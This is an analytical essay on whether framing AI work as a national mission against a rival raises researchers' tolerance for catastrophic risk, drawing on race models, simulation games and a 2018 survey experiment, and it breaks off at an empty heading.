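# How National-Mission Framing Shapes AI Researchers' Tolerance for Catastrophic Risk

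## What national-mission framing is and what it might change

National-mission framing describes work on artificial intelligence (AI) as a duty to one's own country, usually against a named rival. For example, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration released in July 2025, begins, "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". In 2023, by contrast, a group of AI scientists and company heads signed a statement saying, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as AI professors from Chinese universities, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

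An AI researcher can agree with both sentences. It is still unclear whether regularly hearing the first kind of talk makes researchers more willing to accept catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of mass death, permanent loss of human control over AI, or human extinction. If it does, their attitudes to safety work, pauses and openness about dangers probably shift too.

### Three framings, usually mixed

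The 2023 sentence is an example of shared-human framing, which presents AI as a project whose benefits and dangers fall on all people alike. Democratic-bloc framing, which presents AI work as a duty to keep democracies ahead of authoritarian states, lies somewhere between that and national-mission framing. The investor Marc Andreessen used it in an essay against AI safety regulation. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" was that China, rather than "the United States and the West", might win global dominance. He sided with a group of countries and also ranked losing the contest above every other danger. A reader who accepts that ranking has a reason to take more chances with the others.

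Official documents blend all three. *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary by staff of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reprints long stretches of the administration's Action Plan. The administration writes there that "the United States and its allies" must win the race, and by the end of the introduction that the race is America's to win. Vivek Chilukuri, one of the commentators, saw a tension between calling for dominance in public and asking allies to build on American technology. The administration also concedes that how the most advanced systems work is poorly understood, and proposes a government research programme on AI control and interpretability, the study of why a model produces a given output.

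China's State Council also combined competition with caution in its national AI plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) of the plan describes AI as "a new focus of international competition" in which China must build a first-mover advantage. But the plan also tells officials to minimize risk, keep AI controllable and work with other countries on shared problems. The risks in question were mostly lost jobs, privacy violations and social instability rather than extinction. National-mission framing is therefore a matter of degree, and assigning each country a single framing ignores much of what its researchers read.

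### Believing in a risk and accepting it

Suppose two researchers, A and B, both think their project has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, but A wants to stop and B wants to continue. They have the same risk belief but differ in risk tolerance, the highest chance of catastrophe at which a person still thinks the work should continue. If they were surveyed only on how likely disaster is, their answers would be identical.

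Some simple arithmetic helps to show where the difference could come from. Let *r* be the chance that a rival builds the system if the researcher's own side stops, and *q* the chance that the rival's version ends in catastrophe. Let *v* be how bad a rival's victory without catastrophe would be, as a fraction of how bad the catastrophe would be. Someone who wants only to avoid bad outcomes should then continue as long as the project's own risk stays below

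*t* = *r* × [*q* + (1 − *q*) × *v*].

Say that A and B both put *r* at 50% and *q* at 10%. A minds only the catastrophe itself, whoever causes it, so *v* is 0 and the ceiling *t* comes out at 5%. B thinks a rival's victory would be a fifth as bad as catastrophe, so *v* is 0.2 and the ceiling is 14%. At a project risk of 10%, A stops and B continues. But A can reach the same decision as B with no change of values at all. If A comes to believe that the rival is 90% likely to go ahead and has a 15% chance of disaster, A's ceiling rises to 13.5%. (The sum leaves out the benefits of success, personal gain, and every option between stopping and full speed, so the numbers are only an illustration.)

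Safety engineers use the term in nearly the same way. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) defines risk tolerance as the amount of risk a society or an individual will withstand, and distinguishes it from the risk threshold, the level above which somebody has to act. Khlaaf and Myers West take both ideas from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop the bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima. Starr later proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people per year. A 10% chance of extinction exposes each person to a risk of death a thousand times that annual limit.

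Starr wrote during a nuclear arms race and still wanted strict limits, which is slight evidence that a national mission doesn't automatically make people reckless. Khlaaf and Myers West think today's AI developers have used talk of an arms race with China to loosen the limits that Starr's generation set. They say the same about talk of "existential" risk, which suggests that appeals to humanity as a whole can also be used to speed up AI development. However, they write about military and safety-critical systems, and they infer motives from published arguments without measuring any researcher's tolerance for risk.

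### Three places where a change would show

Safety effort is the time, staff and computing power that people devote to making a system safe, and their willingness to delay a release until that work is done. A January strategy memo from the US Department of War (2026) is among the plainest official statements of the trade-off between safety effort and speed. In it, the Secretary of War told Pentagon leaders to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", alignment being how well a system does what people intend. He listed testing and certification rules among possible "blockers" and set up a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. He was directly telling them to tolerate more risk because of a race. However, the memo concerns the military's adoption of AI models, and he was not addressing the people who build them or discussing extinction.

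Supporting a pause or pacing is separate from working on safety. A pause halts the development of more capable systems, while pacing deliberately limits how fast capabilities grow. A researcher with a strong sense of national mission might work hard on safety and still reject both, because they believe the rival would use the time to gain ground.

Disclosure means telling outsiders about a system's dangers, test results, accidents or safety practices. National-mission framing could affect disclosure even by researchers whose tolerance for risk doesn't change, because a rival can also learn from a report that warns the public. President Trump's order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) created one such mission, a national programme of AI for science with classification rules and strict vetting of everyone who uses its computing platform. The Energy Secretary must report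 to the president every year on six topics, which include the platform's capabilities, research results and partnerships but not accidents or safety.

These outcomes need not change in the same direction. The Action Plan calls for interpretability research partly because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. A government could therefore fund more safety work, oppose any slowdown and publish less, all for the same national reason.

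### Four explanations for a link

If researchers who talk about a national mission do turn out to accept more risk, there could be at least four reasons, with quite different implications for anyone hoping to change their tolerance for risk.

The framing might change researchers' values. A researcher who often hears that the country's future depends on the project may come to see a rival's victory as a disaster in itself, which raises *v* in the sum above. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) made an early version of this argument, saying that thinking in national teams influences individual researchers and encourages recklessness, and that people could instead treat AI as a cooperative global project. Hagendorff did not test this claim, and his main finding gives some reason to doubt it. He compared 21 sets of AI ethics guidelines and concluded that they mostly fail to affect practitioners'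 decisions. National rhetoric may also have little effect, though a government can back it with money and contracts.

The framing might instead change researchers' beliefs about the rival without changing their values, which would raise *r* and *q*. A researcher persuaded that Chinese developers are close behind and careless could conclude that stopping makes catastrophe more likely. Better information could then reverse the effect. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) mainly addresses beliefs of this kind. He describes a widespread assumption that each month of extra speed is worth more to national security than anything oversight could save. He disputes its factual basis, arguing that a lead gained by cutting safeguards would not last because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Someone who already believed in the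 race might instead take the same figures as evidence that the rival is right behind.

Another possibility is that real competition produces both the national-mission talk and the tolerance for catastrophic risk. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a security dilemma, in which each state's attempt to protect itself makes the other less safe. If the first country to build AI far beyond human ability could dominate the rest, fear of coming second is reasonable however politicians talk, and changing the talk would change little. How much of this competition exists is disputed. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. A critique quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) goes further, calling the US-China race largely a fiction, promoted almost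 entirely in the West, while the actual race is between companies based mainly in the United States. Abiri, by contrast, sees competitive arguments against regulation at work in both countries. The 2017 plan partly supports him, because it shows that Chinese leaders wanted to lead in AI, but that is a much weaker aim than racing to superintelligence at any risk.

In the last explanation, tolerance for risk comes first and the framing follows. People who already accept high risks, or who already distrust China, may be the ones who join a project with a national mission, while the cautious may leave or never apply. This is a selection effect. Tolerance can also come first within one person, when someone who wants to continue for the money, the status or the science uses the rival as a more respectable reason. Abiri says that the race argument survives because it suits companies that dislike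 oversight and politicians who like simple stories, and Transformer's reporters trace how technology firms brought it to Washington. Evidence that the argument benefits the people who make it doesn't show that they disbelieve it.

RAND's survey of 2,000 American adults, *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), gives some support to the idea that people already see a rivalry with China before they encounter national-mission framing. In the survey, 72% rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or more on a ten-point scale. People who knew more about AI rated it higher, but they were no more or less worried about China taking the lead. The RAND analysts infer that this worry comes from general attitudes to China. AI researchers may differ from the public, and RAND did not sample them separately.

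### How the framing spread

China's State Council released its AI plan in July 2017. The plan aimed for China to keep pace with the world's best by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030, with a core industry worth over 1 trillion yuan. In the same year, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world".

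Within months, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned about the rhetoric in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They separated the dangers of a race narrative from those of an actual race, and most later work depends on that distinction. They thought both the narrative and the race were present, since talk of strategic advantage was growing and China's announced goals were a real change in strategy. Either one, they argued, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They also asked what researchers could do about it, and which other descriptions of AI might encourage collaboration. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) similarly argued that describing AI as an arms race misjudges its risks and adds new ones.

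The story still spread in Washington, under both parties. In 2024, as Rendall and colleagues recount, a congressional commission on US-China relations recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches capable humans at most mental tasks. In January 2025, the journalists Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen wrote that every background conversation with President Biden's senior officials had come back to China.

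The Action Plan of July 2025 turned the narrative into a general policy. It compared the contest with the space race, promised to dismantle "unnecessary regulatory barriers", and proposed to limit federal AI funding for states whose AI rules might make the money less effective. *Against the new space race*, a scholarly critique, objects that this comparison makes technology look like a zero-sum game and pushes governments to regulate less. In November 2025, Trump issued the Genesis Mission order, which called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order matters more for researchers than most speeches do because it brings national laboratories, universities and companies into one programme and provides for fellowships and internships, so some young scientists will work directly on a project presented as a national mission. Its stated purpose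 is scientific discovery in fields such as fusion and biotechnology, and it contains no plan to build superintelligence. By September 2026, Trump had reduced the argument to the slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### The missing experiment

A direct test would randomly assign staff at frontier developers, the companies and institutes that build the most capable AI systems of their time, to read about the same project as either a national mission or a shared human undertaking. Both groups would get identical facts about the rival. Participants would then say how likely they think catastrophe is, the highest risk of it they would accept, and what they would decide about safety work, pacing and disclosure. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on AI researchers. It would be hard to do well because the population is small, many of its members owe their employers confidentiality, and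 most have heard both framings for years, so one more paragraph might barely change their answers.

Indirect evidence is still informative because different kinds have different weaknesses. Mathematical models can show when a competitor has an incentive to take more risk, but they rest on assumptions about how people respond. Randomized experiments on the public can show that wording causes a change, but the participants aren't AI researchers. Surveys of AI researchers cover the relevant group but can't separate the effect of framing from selection. Historical cases involve scientists who faced real decisions under a real national mission, although they worked on a different technology. Public acts, such as the letter that AI company staff signed in July 2026 or the essay that Amodei published that September, show what people will defend publicly, which may differ from what they think.

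If wording changed how much risk the public would accept even with the facts about the rival held fixed, and the highest risk researchers would accept rose after their own governments began talking about a race but before the rival did anything new, the case that framing changes values would be fairly strong. If researchers' limits followed the rival's actual progress regardless of what their governments said, real competition would be the better explanation.

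## What models of a technology race predict

Game theorists have built mathematical models of races in which competitors can go faster by being less careful. Most of these models include a number for how much a competitor minds losing, which is probably the number that national-mission framing would raise. Modellers can calculate how much more dangerous the race would become if this number rose, but they choose its value themselves, so the models can't explain what makes it rise.

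### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum *µ*. It then picks a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as hoped. Otherwise, there is a disaster.

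A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who builds the AI so long as it works, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as the disaster. (This is the same quantity as *v* in the earlier sum about researchers A and B.)

How safe will the teams be? Take the simplest case, in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose a team trims its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*:

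- Its chance of winning goes up by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, because the AI works with probability *s* either way and the team loses *e* if it belongs to someone else. So the gain is *εse*/*µ*.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case disaster is now more likely by *ε*. So the cost is *ε*/*n*.

Teams keep cutting safety until a further cut would no longer benefit them. They stop at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that value is above 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If *µ*/(*en*) is at most 1, the chance of disaster at this equilibrium is 1 − *µ*/(*en*).

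Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which teams know only their own capability, or everyone's. Their three formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* = 1, so that capability and corner-cutting count about equally:

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
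| Only their own | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Doubling enmity adds between 11 and 50 percentage points of risk. Adding teams also increases risk in every row of the table. But in cases outside the table, more teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams cut corners in that situation, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

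The modellers were surprised to find that complete ignorance is always safest, since a team that doesn't know where it stands has little reason to take risks. Once teams know their own capability, learning about each other's can lower the risk when enmity is mild but raise it when enmity is high. At *e* = 0.5 in the table, openness lowers the risk compared with private knowledge. At *e* = 1 it makes no difference, but it would raise the risk if capability mattered more (a higher *µ*).

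I wouldn't read these percentages as forecasts, since nobody knows *µ* for AI.

### Uncertainty about who is ahead

In that model the team with the highest score always wins, which is unrealistic for research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds chance to a race between two states. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. When decisiveness is low, the weaker state often wins, but when it is very high, the state with even the slightest lead wins, as in the earlier model.

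More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners gives a larger advantage. Decisiveness also affects whether openness is safer than secrecy. When states can see each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and feel less pressure to race, or that they are nearly level and drop their precautions. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy up to a decisiveness of about 6 and riskier above that. They expect openness to be safer during early research and riskier near the end of a race.

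A state can also take risks because it wrongly thinks it is behind. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their model, so it doesn't test the model, and a hurried build-up is only loosely similar to skipping safety work. But the case does show that a false belief about a rival can make a state rush, as a change in its values might.

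Their most useful point for framing is that enmity depends on both existing hostility and how much the loser stands to lose. The United States would presumably have accepted less risk to beat Britain to the atomic bomb than to beat Germany. Even bitter enemies won't accept much risk to be first to build a slightly better fighter jet. A speaker can therefore raise enmity by making the rival sound worse or by making the technology sound more decisive. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner did both in 2024 when he wrote that in the race to AGI (artificial general intelligence) "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

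Framing the race as one between democracies and autocracies may itself reduce safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do. In their model, a democracy chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it expects the autocracy to cut corners. The assumption comes from research on military casualties and may not carry over to AI, but people who believe it have a reason to hurry even if it is wrong.

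In highly decisive races, risk climbs steeply as enmity rises from low levels, then levels off. If AI is that kind of race, even fairly friendly competitors face high risk, and harsher rhetoric adds little because the risk is already near its maximum.

### How much risk would someone accept?

The race models predict the level of safety that teams end up with. Risk tolerance can be calculated more simply, by comparing racing with holding back. The earlier calculation about researchers A and B compared continuing with stopping. The numbers are again purely illustrative.

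Keep the same values: 1 for success by one's own side, 1 − *e* for a rival's success and 0 for catastrophe. Suppose that, if no catastrophe occurs, one's own side wins with probability 0.8 by racing and 0.4 by holding back. Holding back still carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, for instance because the rival may cause one. Then:

- Holding back is worth 0.95 × (1 − 0.6*e*).
- Racing with a catastrophe risk of *r* is worth (1 − *r*) × (1 − 0.2*e*).

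Racing and holding back have equal expected value when the risk from racing is *r* = 1 − 0.95(1 − 0.6*e*)/(1 − 0.2*e*). The person prefers to race if the risk is lower than that. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for someone who thinks their side is well ahead and would have a 0.7 probability of winning even if it held back.

| Enmity | Tolerable risk if holding back wins 40% of the time | Tolerable risk if holding back wins 70% of the time |
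|---|---|---|
| *e* = 0 | 5% | 5% |
| *e* = 0.5 | 26% | 10% |
| *e* = 1 | 52.5% | 17% |

Values change down each column, while beliefs about the race stay the same. Someone who comes to see a rival's victory as half as bad as catastrophe will accept a 26% risk instead of 5%. Only the believed gap changes across each row. At *e* = 0.5, learning that one's side has room to slow down cuts the tolerable risk from 26% to 10%.

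Beliefs about the rival's carelessness matter too. If holding back carries a 20% risk instead of 5%, the first column's figure at *e* = 0.5 rises to 38%. Even someone with no enmity would then accept a 20% risk. A speech about a ruthless rival who is close behind probably works by changing listeners' values and both kinds of belief.

Enmity can in principle go above 1, which means preferring catastrophe to the rival's triumph. Armstrong and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it out of their model. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed such a preference. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the slogan in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, and they fear that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. In the example above, *e* = 0.5 is already enough to make a double-digit risk tolerable.

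The example leaves out the value of getting AI sooner, which matters for shared-human framing. A person who expects AI to cure diseases for everybody might accept a risk well over 5% to get it sooner, without caring which country builds it.

### One national team instead of many

However, a national mission could also make the race less dangerous by reducing the number of teams, if a government merged its country's AI companies into one project. Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers for this reason.

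In the simplest case, the risk of disaster depends only on the teams' enmity (*e*) multiplied by the number of teams (*n*). Five teams with an enmity of 0.5 have a 60% chance of disaster, while two national teams with an enmity of 1 have a 50% chance, so the merger reduces the risk slightly even though enmity doubles. Three teams with an enmity of 0.5 have a 33% chance, so merging them into the same two national teams raises the risk. When teams have more information, going from five teams to two helps much less. The risk falls by less than six percentage points with private knowledge and by about half a point when every team knows everything.

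I think this argument for a national project is real but weaker than it first appears. In the model, every pair of teams has the same enmity, whereas two American companies presumably mind losing to each other less than either minds losing to China. Merging them would leave the stronger rivalry in place. A government can also merge only the teams within its reach. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

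### Does a lead buy safety?

Aschenbrenner argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". In his view, the leading country could use part of its lead for extra safety work at the critical moment, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made a related argument that democracies should stay ahead.

Race models partly support the idea that a lead lets a team be careful. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when every team's capability is public, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by enmity (how much teams dread losing), up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.5 therefore gives complete safety if enmity is 0.5, but a safety level of only 0.5 if enmity is 1. The more a country dreads losing, the bigger the lead it needs to be equally careful. Using national-mission framing to build support for getting ahead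 may also increase the lead required.

The lagging country's choices also matter. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another strategic model, a country that has fallen behind doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up, provided the rivals are only moderately adversarial or the country isn't very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a bargain in which the leader shares some technical discoveries in exchange for the laggard giving up one kind of technology. Whether this prevents a race depends on the size of the gap.

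*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes the lead argument more directly. It grants most of what the argument's supporters believe, including that AGI is feasible soon, but concludes that racing is in no country's interest.

Supporters of racing say that safety researchers need more capable systems, both to study and to help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long with each generation of systems before the next one arrives, so they will have learned less about safety by the time any given level of capability is reached. They also argue that tests for dangerous abilities lose most of their value if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails one, and that some dangers, such as the losing side starting a war to prevent its defeat, need political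 solutions that faster AI research won't produce.

They also doubt that a large lead would last, because a rival could steal the finished model and catch up. In mid-2025 they put AI companies at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only the top level would stop a determined operation by a powerful state. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) likewise warns that espionage could let adversaries keep pace with an American superintelligence project, and that they might attack the project instead.

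Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarize the race in a payoff table. In the racers' version, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do and 0 if only the rival does. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because of the danger, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because they doubt that racing would produce a decisive lead. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

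This is true in the strict sense, but racing is still never worse in the revised table, whatever the rival does. Both choices yield 3 if the rival holds back, and racing yields 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. The conclusion therefore depends on the further claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. With these payoffs, holding back is better only if racing makes the rival more than one and a half times as likely to race, though the paper warns against putting much weight on the exact numbers. For example, if China has a 40% chance of racing when the United States holds back, that chance would have to exceed 60% when the United States races for holding back to be the better choice.

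I'd guess an effect of that size is plausible if the rival isn't yet committed to racing, and much less plausible if it is already racing as fast as it can. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They think this certainty is unrealistic, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, talent still moved between countries, and developers released many leading models openly. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues, including Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, still didn't see the secrecy and controls of the nuclear arms race. They also note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which is odd for a country racing in earnest.

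Even a secure lead helps only if the leader uses it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would treat a safety regime as an important goal, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, treats how intensely an American national project races as a key consideration in whether the project could notice danger and solve its safety problems. The staff's attitudes would matter here, because if researchers joined the project to beat China, it may be hard to persuade them to give up the lead for the sake of safety.

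I think a lead can improve safety under fairly narrow conditions: the gap is large, theft can't close it, the rival doesn't attack, and the people in charge are willing to slow down. High enmity makes at least the last two conditions less likely.

### Simulated races

In simulation games, people play the competing teams. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, report on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Players form four teams, usually the American and Chinese governments and a technology company from each country. Each turn they choose policies and divide their research effort between capabilities and safety, and they can keep some of these choices secret.

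At the end of the game, no team ever delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Many of the players knew the risks well, and in at least ten games more than half of them worked in AI development or governance. Players representing companies often lectured governments on the importance of safety and then neglected it in their own research.

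Players formed national blocs without being told to. Those on the Chinese government and Chinese company teams spent most of their turns at the same table, planning together. In quite a few games the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, which is the danger that *The Manhattan Trap* raises. However, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that nationalization, especially alongside an international agreement, solved the coordination problem best. This fits the argument for fewer teams, though only a few games went that way and deception sometimes wrecked the agreements.

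Players did sometimes agree to pause before anyone reached AGI, and these pauses often prevented a catastrophe. The facilitators also came to think that a good ending often required guarantees that each state would keep its autonomy, whoever won. In the models' terms, such a guarantee lowers enmity by making defeat less bad, even if the two sides still dislike each other. The facilitators, who live in Britain and the United States, say they became more accepting of a Chinese victory on these terms, so enmity seems to have fallen in at least three people who spent years thinking about the alternatives.

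The games are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The three facilitators designed the game, decided what happened when players tried something unusual, and then wrote up their own impressions, with written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The rules included victory conditions, which gave players a reason other than patriotism to finish first. Players who gambled did not risk their real jobs, friendships or lives. Every session began as a race, so there is no comparison group that played the same game as a shared human project. The games make it plausible that people who understand the danger will still press ahead in a race, but they don't show whether a national label made players do so.

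### Why a model can't show that words matter

These models take enmity as a given number and do not represent its possible sources, such as speeches, news stories or employers' mission statements. If national-mission framing raises enmity, the models predict less safety in most conditions. They would predict the same if a real military threat raised it, so they cannot be used to tell which of these happened.

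An observer cannot easily infer enmity from behaviour either. In the simplest race model, an observer can infer only the product of enmity and the number of teams from a team's safety level, so a two-way race with high enmity can look the same as a race with lower enmity and more teams. The break-even example has the same problem. A person who accepts a 26% risk might have an enmity of 0.5 and believe that holding back wins 40% of the time, or have an enmity of about 0.35 and believe that it wins only 20% of the time. To tell which, an observer has to ask about the person's values and beliefs separately.

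Enmity can also change for reasons other than rhetoric. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) recounts how, in the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for locks against unauthorized nuclear detonation. Both sides saw a benefit in preventing an accident. They cooperated on safety during an intense national contest, and their cooperation does not show that the contest had softened.

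These models also omit disagreement within each competing team or state, which matters particularly for AI researchers. Each competitor has a single set of values. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI between two identical players and acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also be in the race. Even a model that included them all would treat each as a single decision-maker. A government might have an enmity of 0.9 while the engineers it depends on have 0.1, and their managers might care mostly about beating another company. Whether the engineers' lower enmity makes any difference depends on whether they can refuse, delay or leave, which a model with one decision-maker per team cannot represent.

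## Experiments and polls that vary how the AI race is described

Modellers have to assume a value for enmity, so testing whether wording can raise it requires an experiment in which similar people read different descriptions of the same race. The closest existing test is in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), for which the polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018.

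### Three messages about one arms race

Everyone in the experiment first read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on AI for uses such as autonomous weapons and surveillance. A control group of 510 people read nothing more. The other three groups, of about 500 each, also read one of these messages, which Zhang and Dafoe's *Appendix B* gives in full:

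- **Stay ahead of China:** Some military and technology leaders want the government to invest much more in AI and to develop military systems with American companies. A leaked memo by a National Security Council official compares China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- **War risk:** Both countries may rush to deploy military AI that they can't fully understand or control, which could lead to a catastrophic accident involving nuclear weapons. Elon Musk calls competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.
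- **Common humanity:** This message repeats the warning about accidents, then quotes Stephen Hawking. He thought AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, but also that researchers could create it "for the good of the world".

All four groups then rated two statements, in random order, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this makes the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on joint research and common safety standards, to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if it has to give up some advantages.

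| Message | Agree with military investment | Mean score | Agree with cooperation | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49% | 0.61 | 49% | 0.55 |
| Stay ahead of China | 48% | 0.54 | 46% | 0.46 |
| War risk | 46% | 0.45 | 50% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 50% | 0.60 | 51% | 0.60 |

The mean scores here are recalculated from the published answers. Each "don't know" counts as the average answer across all groups, following the rule in Zhang and Dafoe's *Appendix A*.

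Zhang and Dafoe concluded that the messages had little effect, except that the war-risk message reduced support for military investment. The nationalist message was expected to raise support for military AI, but mean support fell from 0.61 to 0.54. That fall is probably noise, because with groups this small, chance alone can easily produce a difference of about 0.15 between two means. But a real increase of more than about 0.1 also looks unlikely.

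The direct comparison between the nationalist and common-humanity groups is the closest to a test of national-mission against shared-human framing. The common-humanity group supported cooperation by 0.14 points more, as expected, but this difference is again about what chance could produce. Contrary to expectation, it also supported military investment slightly more.

The effects were probably this small partly because the control group had already read about an arms race with China. The experiment therefore measures what an explicit call to stay ahead adds to a description of a race, but not the effect of describing AI as a race in the first place. The common-humanity message also wasn't a direct opposite of the call to stay ahead, since most of it was about the danger of the race.

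### What the 27% refers to

Zhang and Dafoe report that the war-risk message reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. This is the relative drop in the mean score, which fell from 0.61 to 0.45. The share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points, from 49% to 46%, while the share who disagreed rose from 14% to 20%.

A percentage fall also means little on a scale where zero is only a label for "neither agree nor disagree". If Zhang and Dafoe had numbered the same answers from 1 to 5, the same change would have been a fall of about 5%. The change is roughly 4% of the scale's full length.

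Even this effect might be due to chance. Three messages and two statements gave six comparisons with the control group. If no message had any effect, there would still be roughly a one in four chance that at least one comparison would pass the usual test of significance. A rough recalculation puts the *p*-value for the war-risk effect at 0.02 or 0.03, but a Bonferroni correction for six comparisons would require it to be below about 0.008. Zhang and Dafoe apply this correction to some of their other experiments in *Appendix C*. It is also odd that the common-humanity group barely differed from the control group, since it read the same paragraph about catastrophic accidents as the war-risk group. Perhaps Musk's mention of a world war made the difference.

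However, Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked out a lucky result. A small real effect seems somewhat more likely than no effect. If so, a vivid account of the danger changed people's minds a little, but an appeal to national rivalry did not.

### Wanting to compete and to cooperate

The correlation between people's answers to the two statements was −0.05, so someone's view on military investment barely predicted their view on cooperation. If Americans ranged along a single line from nationalists to cooperators, the correlation would be strongly negative, because those who agreed with one statement would usually reject the other. In the war-risk group, the correlation was slightly stronger but still very weak, at −0.12.

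Zhang and Dafoe infer that many people don't see the two policies as alternatives, and that anyone warning about an arms race has to explain the trade-off. Some respondents may also agree with almost anything an interviewer puts to them, which would push the correlation upwards and could hide a modest real conflict between the two views.

AI researchers' attitudes to their nation are not a reliable guide to their attitudes to safety, so surveys have to measure the two separately. For example, an engineer may have joined an American company to keep the country ahead of China and still want both countries to adopt the same safety standards.

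Neither statement measures risk tolerance, though. A person who accepts very little risk could still agree with the statement because they think military AI makes war less likely.

### Newer experiments on the threat from China

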